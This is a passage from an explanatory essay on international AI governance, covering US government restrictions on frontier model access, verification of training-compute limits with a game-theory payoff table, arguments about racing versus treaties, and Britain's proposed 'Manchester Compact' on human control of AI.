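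The risk analysis firm RANE warns that the interventions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access to become the long-term default.

The direct delays were too short to explain much of that danger. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was delayed by about 12, while most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind. The damage to trust could last longer. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the United States can now withdraw access within days and without regard to alliances. Ball told Axios that the directive undercut the administration's own programme for exporting American AI. After June 2026, a German hospital has a reason to choose an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese. If enough customers do so, each use of the American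 enforcement point will reduce how much AI use it can control.

### What countries could check

An international agreement on AI would need governments to verify each other's compliance. Limits on production would be easier to verify than limits on use, because a large data centre is hard to hide, while a foreign inspector cannot see whether an intelligence service is using a model to break into other countries' networks.

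Still, chips are harder to count than coal mines. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 40 simultaneous 90-day training runs at California's threshold. Inspectors would also have to enter a data centre to learn what its chips were doing, which raises fears of spying.

If two countries could verify a limit on training, whether they would agree to one would depend on how they value the benefits and harms of training. Suppose training a very powerful model gives the country that trains it a benefit of 4 and does an expected harm of 3 to both countries. The table gives country A's result first and country B's second.

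| | B holds back | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A trains | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each country does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train and both end up worse off than if neither had. Climate treaties face the same free-rider problem. Inspection can solve it if a country that catches the other cheating can respond in time by training a model of its own. If a cheater gains 1 when undetected and loses 2 when caught, and the chance of getting caught is p, its expected gain is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2), or 1 − 3p, which is negative once p is above one in three. But discovery may come too late to deter cheating if the first country to build the model gains a lasting advantage.

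Now suppose a government thinks the harm is only 1. It expects to gain 3 by training alone and 2 if both countries train, so it prefers a race to a treaty, even with better inspections.

Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes a slowdown because China would gain an advantage. A treaty that China verifiably obeyed would meet his objections if that is his only concern, but not if he also thinks the dangers are small.

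Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that racing without safeguards is a poor strategy even for a country that cares mainly about its own security. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up regulation for speed gains only a brief lead. When one country races, others also have an excuse to drop their rules, and international commitments shrink to statements of principle. This is a strong objection to claims that deregulation will bring lasting dominance. But fast imitation also undermines a production limit that one country adopts alone, so Abiri's evidence supports joint limits more than unilateral ones.

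AI negotiators need fewer countries to sign than climate negotiators do. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. An agreement between those two governments could cover most large training runs, and together they could press suppliers to keep chips from countries that stayed out. Asheim and Harstad find that climate treaties hold together better when they limit both supply and demand, so members might also restrict the use of models trained outside the agreement. That restriction would be hard to enforce once someone published a model's weights.

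### Proposals so far

A treaty limit on training is still only a proposal. A simple version would cap the number of computing operations in any one training run, and members would have to lower the cap regularly as training methods improved.

Britain is pursuing a less restrictive approach. In a speech to the United Nations, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

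Burnham hopes to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These conditions would apply to how companies develop and run AI, without capping training. They would require less of each government than a cap, so more governments may sign, but outsiders would find it much harder to verify "human control" than a number of chips.

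The compact is also only a proposal, as is the global forum for AI standards that company leaders discussed with Trump at the G7 summit in June. Unlike Britain, the United States has shown that it can stop a model worldwide, and it did so without consulting the countries that lost access.
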